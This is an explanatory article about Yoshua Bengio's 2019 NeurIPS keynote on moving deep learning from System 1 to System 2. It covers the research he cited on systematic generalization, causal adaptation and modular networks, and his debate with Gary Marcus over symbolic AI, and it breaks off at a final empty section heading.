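# Yoshua Bengio's 2019 Keynote "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning"

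## What did Bengio say deep learning still lacked?

*From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* is a keynote lecture that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave in Vancouver on 11 December 2019. It was a Posner Lecture, one of the invited talks at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major annual machine learning conference. The lecture was about deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data by adjusting their numerical weights. Bengio argued that these networks could do only part of what human minds do. He named the missing abilities and proposed extending neural networks to provide them.

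Bengio had helped build the field he was criticizing. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal and head of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Deep learning was doing well at the time, especially in recognizing images and speech. Its best-known language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. OpenAI initially withheld that version for fear of misuse, then released it five weeks before the lecture, after other groups had released larger models.

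In his opening remarks, Bengio said some people thought it might be enough to use larger data sets, larger models and faster computers, or to "just get a bigger brain", as quoted in TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019). He disagreed mildly, saying "I'm not quite of this opinion", according to Coconote's *Exploration of System 2 Recognition in Artificial Intelligence*, a machine transcript of the talk. He thought something qualitative was missing. He had been blunter at a Montreal conference that October, where he said "I don't think so", according to Synced's *Yoshua Bengio on Human vs Machine Intelligence*.

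In both remarks, Bengio doubted that scale would be sufficient, but he did not claim it was useless. Two years later, in *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that scaling up often improves performance dramatically, and cited the gain from GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They still held that scaling alone could not overcome certain deficiencies.

Bengio had three complaints about the systems of the day. One was that they needed far more data than a person to learn a new task. Two months earlier, in his slides for a lecture at Peking University, *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning*, Bengio (2019) had explained that this hurts most in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, because real actions can be lethal, experience is costly, and nobody has a good simulator of a world with humans in it. TechTalks gave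 the example of OpenAI's Dota networks, which played the video game for the equivalent of 45,000 years before they beat the world champions.

The systems also depended on labels from people. Somebody has to label photographs of cats and dogs before a network can learn to tell them apart. Labeling is expensive, and needing it fell short of the aim of deep learning, which was supposed to discover such concepts by itself. Finally, the systems made "stupid errors". They performed badly when conditions changed, and small deliberate alterations to an input could cause mistakes. In the Peking slides, Bengio took such errors as evidence that the systems' understanding was very shallow.

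### System 1 and System 2

Bengio took the terms "System 1" and "System 2" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, intuitive, unconscious thinking. System 2 is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking that a person can put into words.

Bengio illustrated the two systems mainly with driving. Driving home through familiar streets takes little attention, so the driver can chat with a passenger. In an unknown city, the same driver has to read the signs, follow directions and watch every corner, and will ask the passenger to be quiet. Adding 34 and 56 in one's head, programming, planning and logic also belong to System 2. On his slide, Bengio wrote "Current DL" (deep learning) under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2.

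The driving example matters more to Bengio's argument than the arithmetic one. The driver in the new city is slower, but Bengio was interested in how the driver copes at all on unfamiliar streets, by combining familiar pieces of knowledge in a new way. He described this as a more powerful kind of generalization. His case for System 2 was therefore based on a claim about learning as well as one about reasoning, and the list of what was missing reflects both.

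### The list of missing capabilities

Bengio put on one slide what he thought deep learning needed in order to reach human-level AI:

- out-of-distribution generalization and transfer, meaning good performance on cases that come from a different distribution than the training data, and quick learning of new tasks;
- higher-level cognition, under which he placed high-level semantic representations, compositionality and causality;
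- the agent's perspective, meaning better models of the world and the active seeking of knowledge.

The last line on the slide was about the connections among all of these. Bengio called that a big theme of the talk and said progress on one would bring progress on the others.

Deep learning's founders wanted networks to learn several levels of representation, the highest of which would match the concepts that people express in words. Bengio said that many of those concepts concern causes and effects. An agent can learn what causes what by intervening, which means changing one variable or mechanism in a system instead of only observing it. It can also build a world model, an internal account of how its surroundings respond. But its actions change the data it receives, which undermines the assumption behind most machine learning theory.

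### Why identical distributions were a problem

Researchers abbreviate that assumption as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Suppose that each training example, an input x with its correct answer y, is an independent draw from one probability distribution P(x, y), and that the test cases are draws from the same P. Then a predictor's average error on a large fresh sample comes close to its expected error on all future cases. If the future cases come from another distribution Q, nothing follows about them until somebody adds an assumption that relates Q to P. Bengio accepted this. Without the i.i.d. assumption, he said, one could say nothing about generalization, so anyone who gives it up has to put another in its place. (His own candidate concerned the way in which agents change the world.)

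Bengio wanted to drop the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, because it is false for anything that acts. An agent that walks into another room receives different data as a result. The data can also change because other agents act, because times, sensors and goals vary, or because the agent's body changes, as a child's does. Rare events with severe consequences are another problem, since a training set may contain hardly any.

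Researchers often force the assumption to hold by pooling their data, shuffling it, and splitting it at random into training and test sets. Bengio objected with a remark from his friend Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher who had given a keynote on the subject that year, *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance* (2019). Bottou worded it this way in later slides, *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance* (2020): "Nature does not shuffle the examples. We do!"

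*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show what shuffling destroys. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can do well on such pictures by labelling every green landscape a cow, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. Anyone who keeps the two sets apart can see that the association between cows and pasture varies, a sign that the link is unreliable, but shuffling the sets together removes that clue.

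Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a case small enough to compute. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ is random with variance σ²;
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²;
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). When σ² is 10, the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. When σ² is 20, they are about 0.05 and 0.95. This change shows that the rule depends on circumstances, whereas a prediction from X₁ alone has the weight 1 in both data sets. Pooling equal amounts of the two data sets hides this dependence, because it gives a single pair of weights, about 0.06 and 0.94. The pooled rule relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y. If someone then intervenes and sets X₂ to a million, the prediction becomes absurd, although Y has not changed.

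### The evidence on systematic generalization

Of the items on the list, Bengio cited the most direct experimental evidence for compositionality, the building of complex representations or meanings from reusable parts. He said neural networks already had two forms of it, since a network can respond to new combinations of the features it has learned, and each of its layers builds on the one below. In his view, they still lacked systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts, including combinations with zero probability under the training distribution. People do this when they follow a science-fiction story or realize that a car's headrest could break its window in an emergency.

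The zero probability matters for the "bigger brain" because a larger sample from the same source will eventually contain a combination that is merely rare, but never one that has no chance of occurring.

Bengio cited two studies by name. Both trained networks on small artificial tasks, and neither tested a large language model such as GPT-2, so their results describe particular networks from 2017 and 2018.

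Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a task called SCAN, in which a network translates a command in simplified English into a series of actions. For the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" the correct output is `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`. The vocabulary has 13 words and 6 actions, and a small grammar generates all 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

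| Split | Training set | Test set | Best variant for that split | Best variant overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | the other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | commands needing up to 22 actions | commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" only on its own; other actions in all combinations | combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
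| "Jump" | "jump" only on its own; other actions in all combinations | combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

A network that handled "run", "run twice" and "jump" thus failed on "jump twice". It failed because the training set showed the action JUMP only with the bare command. By contrast, the training set showed LTURN, the action for "turn left", in many contexts, because commands such as "walk left" also produce it.

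One network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong, which would be surprising if it had grasped the rule. However, when Lake and Baroni added 8 different combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many examples where a single rule would have been enough. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find the task easy, but did not test this.

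Baroni soon helped to qualify the result. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Joost Bastings, Baroni and three colleagues repeated the experiments with more careful tuning and found that networks with attention generalized to some degree. Attention is a learned mechanism for selecting which information to use at each step. Dessì and Baroni tried convolutional networks in 2019. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these scored better, but their errors were still unsystematic.

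The other study came largely from Bengio's own institute. In *Systematic Generalization* (2018, presented at a 2019 conference), Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues asked networks yes-or-no questions about pictures of five scattered letters and digits, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The 36 characters and 4 spatial relations allow 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character, and the test questions used all the remaining pairs. Every version used a million training examples, so a shortage of pictures cannot explain the failures.

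Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, had error rates below 1% when training covered every pair. In the hardest version, MAC's average error rate was 13.7% and FiLM's was 34.7%. A neural module network, which assembles a small network for each question from reusable modules, did almost perfectly when the modules formed a tree, in which two could each locate one character and a third could compare their positions. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same modules in a chain, the network did barely better than guessing.

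They had wired the tree by hand, however. When the model had to learn whether to use a tree or a chain, the outcome depended heavily on the tree's initial probability. At 10%, the model trained on the hardest version settled on the chain, with error rates of 32% or 48% depending on the type of module. At 90%, error rates stayed below 1%. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that systematic generalization may require explicit priors, which are assumptions built into a learning system that favour some solutions over others.

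Bengio also previewed a newer test, CLOSURE, which puts familiar phrases into unfamiliar kinds of question about pictures of simple objects. He told the audience that current methods "fail completely" on it, which was an overstatement. In workshop slides three days later, *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) reported that MAC and FiLM struggled on six of CLOSURE's seven tests, while a system that first turned each question into a small program struggled on the tests involving logic. He marked it as surprising that an existing type of module network did badly even when the researchers gave it the correct wiring. A version with redesigned modules did better.

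## How did Bengio propose to supply what was missing?

Bengio wanted to keep neural networks and learning from data, and to add new priors drawn from research on human consciousness and causation. He started with attention, which was already widely used, then moved to more speculative ideas about how a mind represents the world, how the world changes, and how to divide a network into parts.

### Attention and names

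Bengio and two colleagues had introduced "soft" attention for machine translation in 2014. Attention lets a network focus on the few words of an English sentence that it needs to choose the next French word. By 2019 attention was the core of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2.

Each item that the network can attend to has two vectors, a key and a value. The part of the network that needs information produces a third vector, a query. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score for each item. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted mixture of the values:

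Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. If three items have scaled scores of 4, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the output is nearly a copy of the first value. The weights vary smoothly with the scores, so ordinary training can teach the network where to attend.

In a network without attention, each unit always takes its input from the same units. Attention selects the inputs as the network runs, but the receiving unit then gets a value with nothing to identify what it describes. Bengio proposed sending the key along with the value, as a name. Other parts of the network can then keep track of an object by its name, a technique programmers call indirection.

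In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) compared this with a function in a computer program. The query describes the type of argument the function accepts, and any object with a matching key can be passed as that argument. Whether this amounts to symbol manipulation is disputed. Goyal and Bengio acknowledged that existing attention still lacked discrete types, hard choices between arguments, and a way to reason about which modules and variables belong together in a given context.

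### The consciousness prior

In the talk, Bengio connected attention with global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the neuroscientists Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene developed. According to this theory, conscious processing is a bottleneck. Many specialized processes run in parallel in the brain, but only a little of their content gets through at any moment. The brain stores that content in short-term memory and broadcasts it widely, and the content then influences perception and action.

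Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, had already described a network with a similar bottleneck. It has two high-level states:

- hₜ = F(sₜ, hₜ₋₁), a large "unconscious" state that summarizes the current observation sₜ and the recent past;
- cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ), a tiny "conscious" state that attention selects from hₜ, given the previous conscious state and some random noise zₜ.

F and C are both recurrent networks. The noise varies the selection, which is useful for exploring different plans or interpretations.

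Bengio used "consciousness" to mean a function, the ability to focus on information that is then available for verbal report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. He explicitly set aside qualia, the felt qualities of experience, so the proposal does not imply that such a network would feel anything.

The prior itself is an assumption about the variables that people put into words. Bengio's example was the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground". It mentions very few things, yet its prediction is almost certain to be right. Individual pixels do not generally allow such short and reliable statements. Bengio expressed this property as a joint probability distribution over all the high-level variables V:

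P(V) ∝ f₁(V_S₁) × f₂(V_S₂) × … × fₘ(V_Sₘ)

Each S is a small subset of the variables, and each f is a term that is large when the values in its subset are compatible. Researchers call this a sparse factor graph. In a later lecture, *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2021) drew the ball example as a diagram with four variables: the ball's position before, whether a hand is holding it, the action of dropping it, and the ball's position afterwards. The same term works for a phone, or for an unknown object called a "zog". The variables need not be independent. For example, a ball in someone's hand moves with the hand.

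This assumption can make the probability tables much smaller. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,576 entries, whereas 20 terms of three variables each have 160 in total. Bengio hoped that the assumption would also push the encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into high-level variables, to find variables for which such short statements hold.

Bengio had no settled answer for how to train the attention. A network rewarded only for accurate prediction will attend to whatever is trivially predictable, even if it is useless. He suggested using the agent's actual reward and encouraging variety. The 2017 paper was purely theoretical and recommended starting with toy experiments. The survey *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) calls the prior an important step for its field, which is an assessment of the idea's influence rather than a test of it.

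### Only a few mechanisms change

To replace the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, Bengio also hypothesized that distributions change because of interventions on just a few causes or mechanisms. Actions are local in space and time, so an agent can rarely alter many unrelated things at once. The change may still look large in the raw data. For example, switching off a lamp alters almost every pixel in a picture of the room, but only one variable in a good description of it.

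Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, gave the example of rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. Suppose that it rains 20% of the time, and that a certain person has an umbrella open 90% of the time in rain and 10% of the time otherwise. The weather then changes, so that it rains 60% of the time. One can describe the situation in the causal direction or in reverse:

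| Model | Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Causal | umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reversed | umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Reversed | rain, given umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Reversed | rain, given no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Only one number changes in the causal model, but all three change in the reversed one.

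Suppose A causes B and each has ten possible values. P(A) has 9 free numbers, because the ten probabilities must sum to 1. P(B | A) has 9 for each of the ten values of A, or 90, which brings the total to 99. The reversed model, with P(B) and P(A | B), also has 99. Both models can fit the original data equally well, so in general no amount of data from that one distribution is enough to tell which variable is the cause.

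If P(A) then changes and P(B | A) does not, the causal model has to relearn only 9 numbers. The reversed model must in general relearn all 99, because P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B) by Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues tested this with 100 random starting distributions and 100 random changes to each. The causal model adapted faster, and the difference was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough new data, the two models became equally good.

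### Speed of adaptation as a training signal

Bengio and colleagues then used this difference to learn the causal direction. Their system holds a probability p that A causes B, where p = σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) and γ is an adjustable number. After each change in distribution, both models learn from a few new examples, and the system computes a penalty, or "regret":

R = −log[ p L(A→B) + (1 − p) L(B→A) ]

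L(A→B) is the product of the probabilities that the first model gave to the new examples, each scored before the model learned from it. L(B→A) is the same product for the reversed model. A model that adapts quickly soon gives the new examples higher probabilities, so its L is larger. The slope of the regret is

dR/dγ = σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A).

Suppose the system starts undecided, with γ = 0 and p = 0.5, and the causal model does better by Δ = 2. The slope is 0.50 − 0.88 = −0.38. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises γ to 0.38 and p to about 0.59. The next change in distribution provides another step. Changes in distribution are normally a nuisance in machine learning, but here they provide information. In the experiments, p went from 0.5 to 1 within 500 episodes, both for variables with 10 values and for variables with 100.

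Real agents see pixels rather than variables already labelled A and B. To approach that problem, Bengio and colleagues mixed two variables by a rotation and had the system learn the angle that separates them. It found a correct angle, but the encoder was the simplest possible, with only one adjustable number. They described the work as a first step that still needed testing on larger causal graphs and richer representations. For larger graphs, Bengio later cited a method by Ke and colleagues, which he said could recover small graphs perfectly after enough changes in distribution.

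The hypothesis that the causal model adapts fastest turned out to be false as a general rule. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, with Bengio among them, pointed out that counting parameters does not settle how fast gradient descent adapts. What matters more is the distance δ between a model's parameters before the change and the best parameters after it. If the cause changes, and both variables have K values, they proved that

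δ(reversed) ≥ K × δ(causal),

which supports the original argument.

If someone intervenes on the effect, the reversed model can adapt faster. In the ten-value case, suppose that an intervention sets B at random, regardless of A. The causal model must now relearn the 90 numbers in P(B | A) and the reversed model 99, so neither has much advantage by this count. Le Priol and colleagues found that the causal model has the shorter distance only if the new distribution of B lies within a certain region. When they generated random distributions as Bengio and colleagues had, with 20 values per variable, the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect.

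The causal model's advantage after changes to the cause was larger than its disadvantage after changes to the effect, so it still did better on an equal mixture of both. But when the distributions were generated differently, its advantage after changes to the cause was slight, and large errors after changes to the effect outweighed it. Fast adaptation is therefore evidence about causal direction only if we already know something about which interventions are likely.

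Later results were favourable but modest. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reported that causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models and overfit less. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extended the distance argument to models with a sensitive attribute and found a tie in adaptation speed when only the distribution of that attribute changed.

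### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

If the world consists of mechanisms that mostly work separately, a network with a similar structure should need to change less when one mechanism changes. Ordinary recurrent networks connect every hidden unit to every other. To represent six fully independent processes, such a network would have to learn to set five sixths of these connections to exactly zero.

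Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, built the separation in. Bengio was one of the project's two senior supervisors. Their network, RIMs for short, consists of several small recurrent networks with their own weights. At every time step:

1. Each module forms a query from its own state and divides its attention between the current input and a blank input made of zeros.
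2. The modules that pay least attention to the blank win the competition. The designer fixes the number of winners, for example four out of six.
3. The winners read the input and update their states, while the others keep theirs unchanged.
4. The winners then use attention again to read from all the modules, including the inactive ones, which may hold information from earlier.

One test was to copy a sequence of ten digits after a long gap. Goyal and colleagues trained the networks with gaps of 50 steps and tested them with gaps of 200. With the longer gap, the error was 0.00 for RIMs, 0.54 for a transformer and 3.56 for an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) of the same size.

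Another test was to recognize handwritten digits from a stream of pixels. The training images measured 14 × 14 pixels and the test images were larger:

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
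| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

With four active modules, RIMs classified the larger images much more accurately than the other models did, although 38.1% accuracy is still poor for recognizing digits. This advantage depended on the number of active modules. With five, RIMs did worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19 and about the same at 24 × 24.

In a simulated running task, Goyal and colleagues disturbed the joints of a two-legged robot. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The reward for RIMs fell from 5,300 to 3,800 with three of six modules active, and from 5,500 to 2,700 with all six active. Here too, much of the benefit came from leaving some modules inactive at each step.

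For Atari video games, Goyal and colleagues replaced the LSTM in an existing reinforcement learning system with RIMs. Of the 41 games in their table, RIMs had a higher average score than the LSTM in 35, a lower one in 5, and the same in one. The average rose from 26,320 to 230,324 in *Demon Attack* but fell from 13,000 to 1,800 in *Kangaroo*. Each average came from only three trials. The systems played the games they had trained on, so these scores are weaker evidence about changed conditions than the copying and digit tests are. In a preliminary test of transfer from three games to 12 others, earlier training helped RIMs in 9 games and the LSTM in 3.

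Bengio's group later added a shared workspace to RIMs, bringing the design closer to global workspace theory. Modules now compete to write to a small common memory, which then goes to all of them, instead of reading from one another in pairs. In a task where an agent must find a goal in an unfamiliar maze of four rooms, Bengio reported a success rate of 0.96 with the workspace, 0.72 for plain RIMs and 0.62 for an LSTM. This result gives some support to the bottleneck in the consciousness prior, though only in a very small environment.

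### Can networks find the right modules?

The separate modules in RIMs do not necessarily learn separate mechanisms. To test whether modules do, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on artificial data. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules, and a signal in the input showed which rule applied. In a simplified version, the signal indicates whether the network should add 1 and 2 or multiply them.

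The researchers compared undivided networks, modular networks that had to learn which module to use, and modular networks in which they assigned one module to each rule. The last kind usually performed best. The modular networks that learned the assignment beat the undivided ones, but often only by a small margin. When there were few rules, the undivided networks often did as well or better. In the networks that learned the assignment, some modules were rarely active while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the selection mechanism only the rule signal helped a little.

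The module network that Bahdanau and colleagues tested had also often failed to find the tree structure it needed. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further priors to learn to divide work well among their modules.

Goyal and Bengio likewise wrote that it was still mostly an open question how to implement these priors efficiently and combine them in one system. They saw much progress in learning to represent objects, but less on the other priors, such as those about interventions and sparse dependencies.

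They also conceded that more data can make up for a weak prior, although it may take exponentially more, because a prior is like "training data in disguise". This matters for the argument about the "bigger brain". Even a good prior may help less when the data set is very large, so they suggested testing priors on tasks where the learner gets only a few examples from the new distribution.

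## Did the keynote concede Gary Marcus's criticisms?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, had argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data. He proposed hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Symbol manipulation means computing with explicit variables, values bound to them, and operations that apply to every value. Much of Bengio's list of gaps in deep learning, which he presented in Vancouver, matched Marcus's criticisms, but Bengio had already published on the same gaps, and he rejected the hybrid approach.

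### The shared diagnosis

Marcus's best-known evidence comes from experiments that he ran in 1997 and published the following year. He trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, so that they only had to copy a number. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers, which end in 0. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrated the typical result with the training examples 2, 4, 8 and 10:

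| Test number | Input | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 12 | 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 14 | 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 3 | 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 9 | 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copied even numbers it had never seen, but it got every odd number wrong because it always gave 0 as the last digit. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

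The network failed because nothing in how it learned made it treat the last digit like the others. Training changes each weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it. The last input was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the last output unit learned to give 0 whatever the other digits were.

The training examples fit two rules equally well: "copy every digit", and "copy the first three digits and write 0". People choose the first, but the network's answers in the table fit the second. In Bengio's terms, odd numbers had zero probability under the training distribution, and the network had no prior favouring the rule people choose. Other designs have such priors. Marcus himself pointed out that convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, solves a similar problem when an object moves to a new position. The experiment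 is therefore evidence against one type of network, and Marcus needed newer evidence to extend the criticism to modern deep learning.

He collected that evidence in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which lists ten concerns. Seven of them have close counterparts in the keynote:

| Marcus's concern | One of his examples | Counterpart in the keynote |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People can learn "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from its definition | Needs far more data than people do |
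| Limited transfer | A system trained on the video game *Breakout* failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle | Out-of-distribution generalization and transfer |
| No natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Lake and Baroni's experiments with SCAN | Compositionality |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave" and in "John promised to leave Mary" | System 2 reasoning |
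| Does not inherently distinguish causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together, but neither causes the other | Causality |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Changes in distribution |
| Answers are not fully trustworthy | A network mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | "Stupid errors" |

Marcus's other three concerns were that networks are opaque, hard to engineer with, and poorly integrated with prior knowledge. Bengio partly addressed the last by calling for new priors, but his list did not include the other two. He gave more weight than Marcus did to agents that act and seek knowledge.

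In 2020, Marcus made the modest and accurate claim that the limits of existing networks were "central" to Bengio's keynote. He was also "quite sympathetic" to Bengio's work on causal learning and modules, though he thought that "stronger medicine may be needed".

Marcus used his strongest language for Yann LeCun, not Bengio. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed that human-like AI needs symbolic manipulation. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, called LeCun's new position "a monumental concession". He wrote only that Bengio's System 2 project "looks suspiciously like" an attempt to implement the reasoning and abstraction for which Marcus and others had wanted symbols. In the same sentence, he recalled that Bengio had explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation, so by Marcus's account Bengio had not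 accepted his remedy.

### Who said it first?

Marcus raised the problem of generalization outside the training data two decades before the keynote. In 2012, he also wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning had no way to represent causal relationships and no obvious way to perform logical inferences. He credits the argument to two articles from 1988, one by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn and the other by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince.

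Bengio was also interested in these gaps before 2019. Marcus quotes the end of a 2015 article in *Nature*, in which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called for new paradigms to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". Marcus fairly reads this as an attack on symbols. But in the preceding sentence, the three wrote that major progress would come from systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning. So Bengio already saw reasoning as unfinished work and hoped to achieve it without explicit symbols.

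Bengio's paper on the consciousness prior followed in 2017. In a 2018 interview with the author Martin Ford, quoted by TechTalks, Bengio said the field needed new architectures and training methods to do "the kinds of things that classical AI was trying to do", including reasoning and planning. The keynote continued this work rather than marking a sudden change of mind. On systematic generalization, Bengio's slides cited Lake and Baroni, whose work Marcus had also relied on, but did not mention Marcus.

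### The disagreement over the remedy

Bengio devoted a slide to the contrast between his programme and symbolic AI, the older approach in which people write explicit rules for a computer to follow. He thought symbolic AI did not learn efficiently on a large scale, handled uncertainty badly, and used symbols that had no grounding in perception. In his view it also lacked distributed representations, in which many units jointly represent a concept, so that what a network learns about one concept can help with similar ones.

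Bengio's remaining objection was that a symbolic reasoner has to search for a useful chain of steps among all the possible ones. If ten rules apply at every step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps. He wanted a trained System 1 to suggest the promising ones, much as an experienced chess player considers only a few moves.

On the same slide, Bengio listed his goals: systematic generalization, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and the manipulation of "variables, instances, references & indirection". Marcus defines symbol manipulation by variables, instances, bindings that connect the two, and operations over variables. Both lists include variables and instances, and Bengio's indirection, in which a name stands for whatever object carries it, serves much of the purpose of binding. This overlap is the best evidence for Marcus's interpretation.

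Even so, Bengio wanted neural networks to learn these functions themselves, without a separate symbolic system attached. TechTalks reported that when he used the word "rule" in the talk, he quickly added that he did not mean it in the sense of symbolic AI. When an audience member called his approach a "hybrid", he replied that he was not proposing to combine neural networks with symbolic AI.

The labels do not always distinguish Bengio's position from Marcus's. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go grandmaster, searches a tree of possible moves and uses neural networks to pick out the promising ones. Bengio wanted this kind of trained search, but Marcus counts AlphaGo as a hybrid because the tree is symbolic. He adds that the networks play worse without the tree.

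### The debate in Montreal

Bengio and Marcus debated for two hours at Mila on 23 December 2019, twelve days after the keynote. Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI moderated. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, called the conversation "remarkably civil".

Accounts differ on what Bengio and Marcus agreed about. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that they found common ground on hybrid systems but disagreed about terminology and history. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's recollection that Bengio denied the need for symbol manipulation, unless Smith was using "hybrid" more broadly than Bengio did.

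Marcus was pleased to hear Bengio talk about passing variables by name, an idea from the keynote. He called this a standard symbol-manipulating technique and took it as a sign of a "long-overdue thaw" between the two camps.

They also disagreed about how much structure to build into a network. According to Marcus, Bengio accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but worried about priors that would require more than a few bits of information. Marcus wanted much richer priors, such as frameworks for space, time and causality. He and two colleagues had written out axioms about containers, for example that one object cannot overlap another in space, and that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. He hoped general statements like these would let a robot work out how to use an oddly shaped teapot it had never seen.

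Marcus responded to the objection that rich priors take up too many bits by pointing to biology. Over 90% of human genes are active in the development of the brain, he said, so evolution was not limited to a few small priors, and a computer with gigabytes of memory need not be either. This is a good answer to the objection about space, but it doesn't establish which priors to build in, or whether a network with enough data would learn them anyway. Marcus accepted that the real question was which set of priors best prepares a system to learn. Bengio was adding priors too, so they disagreed about the kind and amount.

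The argument about words continued online. Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* lists five posts from the following nine days. Marcus began with one called "The Deep Learning Pivot", which suggests that he saw a change of direction. Bengio responded, and Marcus replied with "A research program is not a set of techniques". Bengio also posted a definition of deep learning, and on 1 January Marcus posted again about terminology.

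What counts as a concession depends on how deep learning is defined. In 2018, Marcus wrote that deep learning, as people mainly used it, was a statistical technique for classifying patterns with many-layered networks. A network that passes variables by name and reasons about causes goes well beyond that, so anyone who proposes one seems to admit that deep learning is not enough. Bengio regarded deep learning as an approach that could include new architectures and training methods, so for him the same network would be its next stage.

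After the debate, Bengio made a prediction that is less open to disputes over terminology. He bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people perform, by very different means from classical AI. He expected these variants to share human limits, such as handling only a few levels of recursion.

Marcus answered that one would have to look inside the successful network. If its parts corresponded to variables, bindings and operations, it would be a victory for symbol manipulation as well as for neural networks, whatever its designers had intended. If none of them did, symbol manipulation would have lost. The test is fair in principle but hard to carry out on a network with billions of weights.

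### Do code interpreters vindicate hybrids?

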